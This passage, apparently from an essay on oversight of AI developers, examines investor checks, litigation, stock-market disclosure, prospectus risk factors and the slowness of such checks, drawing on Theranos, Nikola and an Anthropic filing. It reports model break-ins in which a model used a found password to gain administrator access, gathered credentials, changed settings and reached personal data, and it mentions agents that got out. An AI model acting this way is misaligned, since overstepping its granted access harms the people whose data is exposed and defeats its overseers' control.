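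Investors in frontier AI developers can do the same with any released model, so they are unlikely to miss a fake. But their checks are financial, and a fund could verify every revenue figure at OpenAI without asking how the company isolates the agents it is testing. Later buyers may still take the presence of famous investors as a sign that someone has looked into safety.

Punishment after the event does not seem to make investors or founders much more careful. *Shining a Light on Founder Fraud and VC Litigation* (Epstein, 2026) reports that founders linked to fraud later start new venture-backed companies about as often as comparable founders do. It also describes research by Abe Cable and Emily Strauss, who found that about a quarter of active venture firms were involved in at least one lawsuit between 2014 and 2025. Cable and Strauss think plaintiffs sue these firms largely because the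 firms can pay, which does not mean that careless firms pay more. The funds' own backers rarely sue, since they usually sign agreements that excuse honest mistakes.

Aran and Packin do not recommend compulsory checks, which they fear would be too rigid and would send founders to less regulated investors. They prefer official guidance, a voluntary industry code and a few prosecutions in the worst cases. This approach seems reasonable for ordinary startups, but it would do little to protect people who aren't part of the investment deal.

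### What a listing adds

Theranos raised most of its money without audited accounts. A listed company must publish them every year, report its results each quarter, and disclose certain important events within days. People who buy shares in its public offering can sue over a material false statement in the prospectus without proving the company meant to deceive them.

Listed shares also give short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, a reason to investigate a company. In September 2020 one short seller, Hindenburg Research, published evidence that the truck maker Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to make it look as if it was driving under its own power. Nikola had been on the stock market for three months, and its founder resigned less than two weeks after the report. Theranos was never listed, so nobody could bet against it in this way.

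SEC staff read a company's prospectus before the company can sell shares. In Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus. Later drafts used more cautious measures of revenue and added more caveats, including a note that one figure counted sales to customers Anthropic later cut off for misusing its models. He inferred that the staff had asked for the changes, although the SEC had not yet published its comments.

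Anthropic had already disclosed break-ins by its models, but the listing also lets investors sue if its account of them is materially false. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes one break-in from the filing, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

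### Ninety pages of warnings

Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills counts about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, more than four times as many as in Meta's.

A warning of this kind is for people who might lose money on the shares, so Anthropic describes dangers to the public mainly in terms of their effect on the company. It warns, for instance, that if its safety measures fall behind its models, the result could be safety incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation that "could adversely affect our business". The law requires Anthropic to describe such a risk to investors but not to stop taking it.

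The warnings also protect Anthropic in court. An investor who loses money when a model causes damage will struggle to claim surprise if the document they relied on to buy shares warned of that damage, and American courts often dismiss complaints about optimistic forecasts that came with specific cautions. Listing every imaginable danger therefore costs a company little and may save it a lot of money. A long list also makes it harder to see which dangers the company's own staff worry about most.

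This protection has a limit. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because it had described the misuse of users' data as something that could happen, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused the data. After that ruling, Anthropic could not safely have presented the break-ins as hypothetical. Reporters also read the filing closely, so the public learned things that a private company might not have disclosed.

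Anthropic's shareholders can do little about risks they dislike, because the co-founders hold most of the votes. The lawyer in Legal 500 mentions current Delaware lawsuits against Meta and the internet company Cloudflare over changes that strengthened or preserved their founders' control. Anthropic wrote its founders' control into its charter before selling shares to the public, so its shareholders would find it harder to complain. They can still sue over a fall in the share price. People injured by a model cannot bring such suits unless they also own shares.

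### Eighteen months is a long time

The harm at Theranos built up gradually, as the company ran about 50,000 tests a month in Arizona. An earlier article would have spared more patients, but the late one still spared some. Slow checks are tolerable when harm accumulates this way, because each month of harm they prevent is roughly the same size, and the total stays small enough for a company or a court to put right.

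These checks are much less useful against a single irreversible disaster. Suppose a developer is running a model that has a 1% chance each month of causing one. If a check stops the model after three months, the chance that the disaster has already happened is about 3%. The chance is about 17% if the check takes 18 months, the time between Shultz's email and Carreyrou's article, and 23% if it takes 26 months, the time Walgreens took to leave. After a disaster, checks can only identify who was responsible.

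AI incidents have so far come to light faster than the problems at Theranos did. The Hugging Face attack became known within days and Anthropic's break-ins within months. But the public learned of them after the agents had got out, and the people best placed to act sooner were the developers' own staff and the evaluators now working beside them. Under SB 53, an employee in a safety role who learns that a dangerous model is about to launch can tell California's attorney general, who would have to persuade a court to stop the launch. He took four months to file his suit after the Hugging Face attack.
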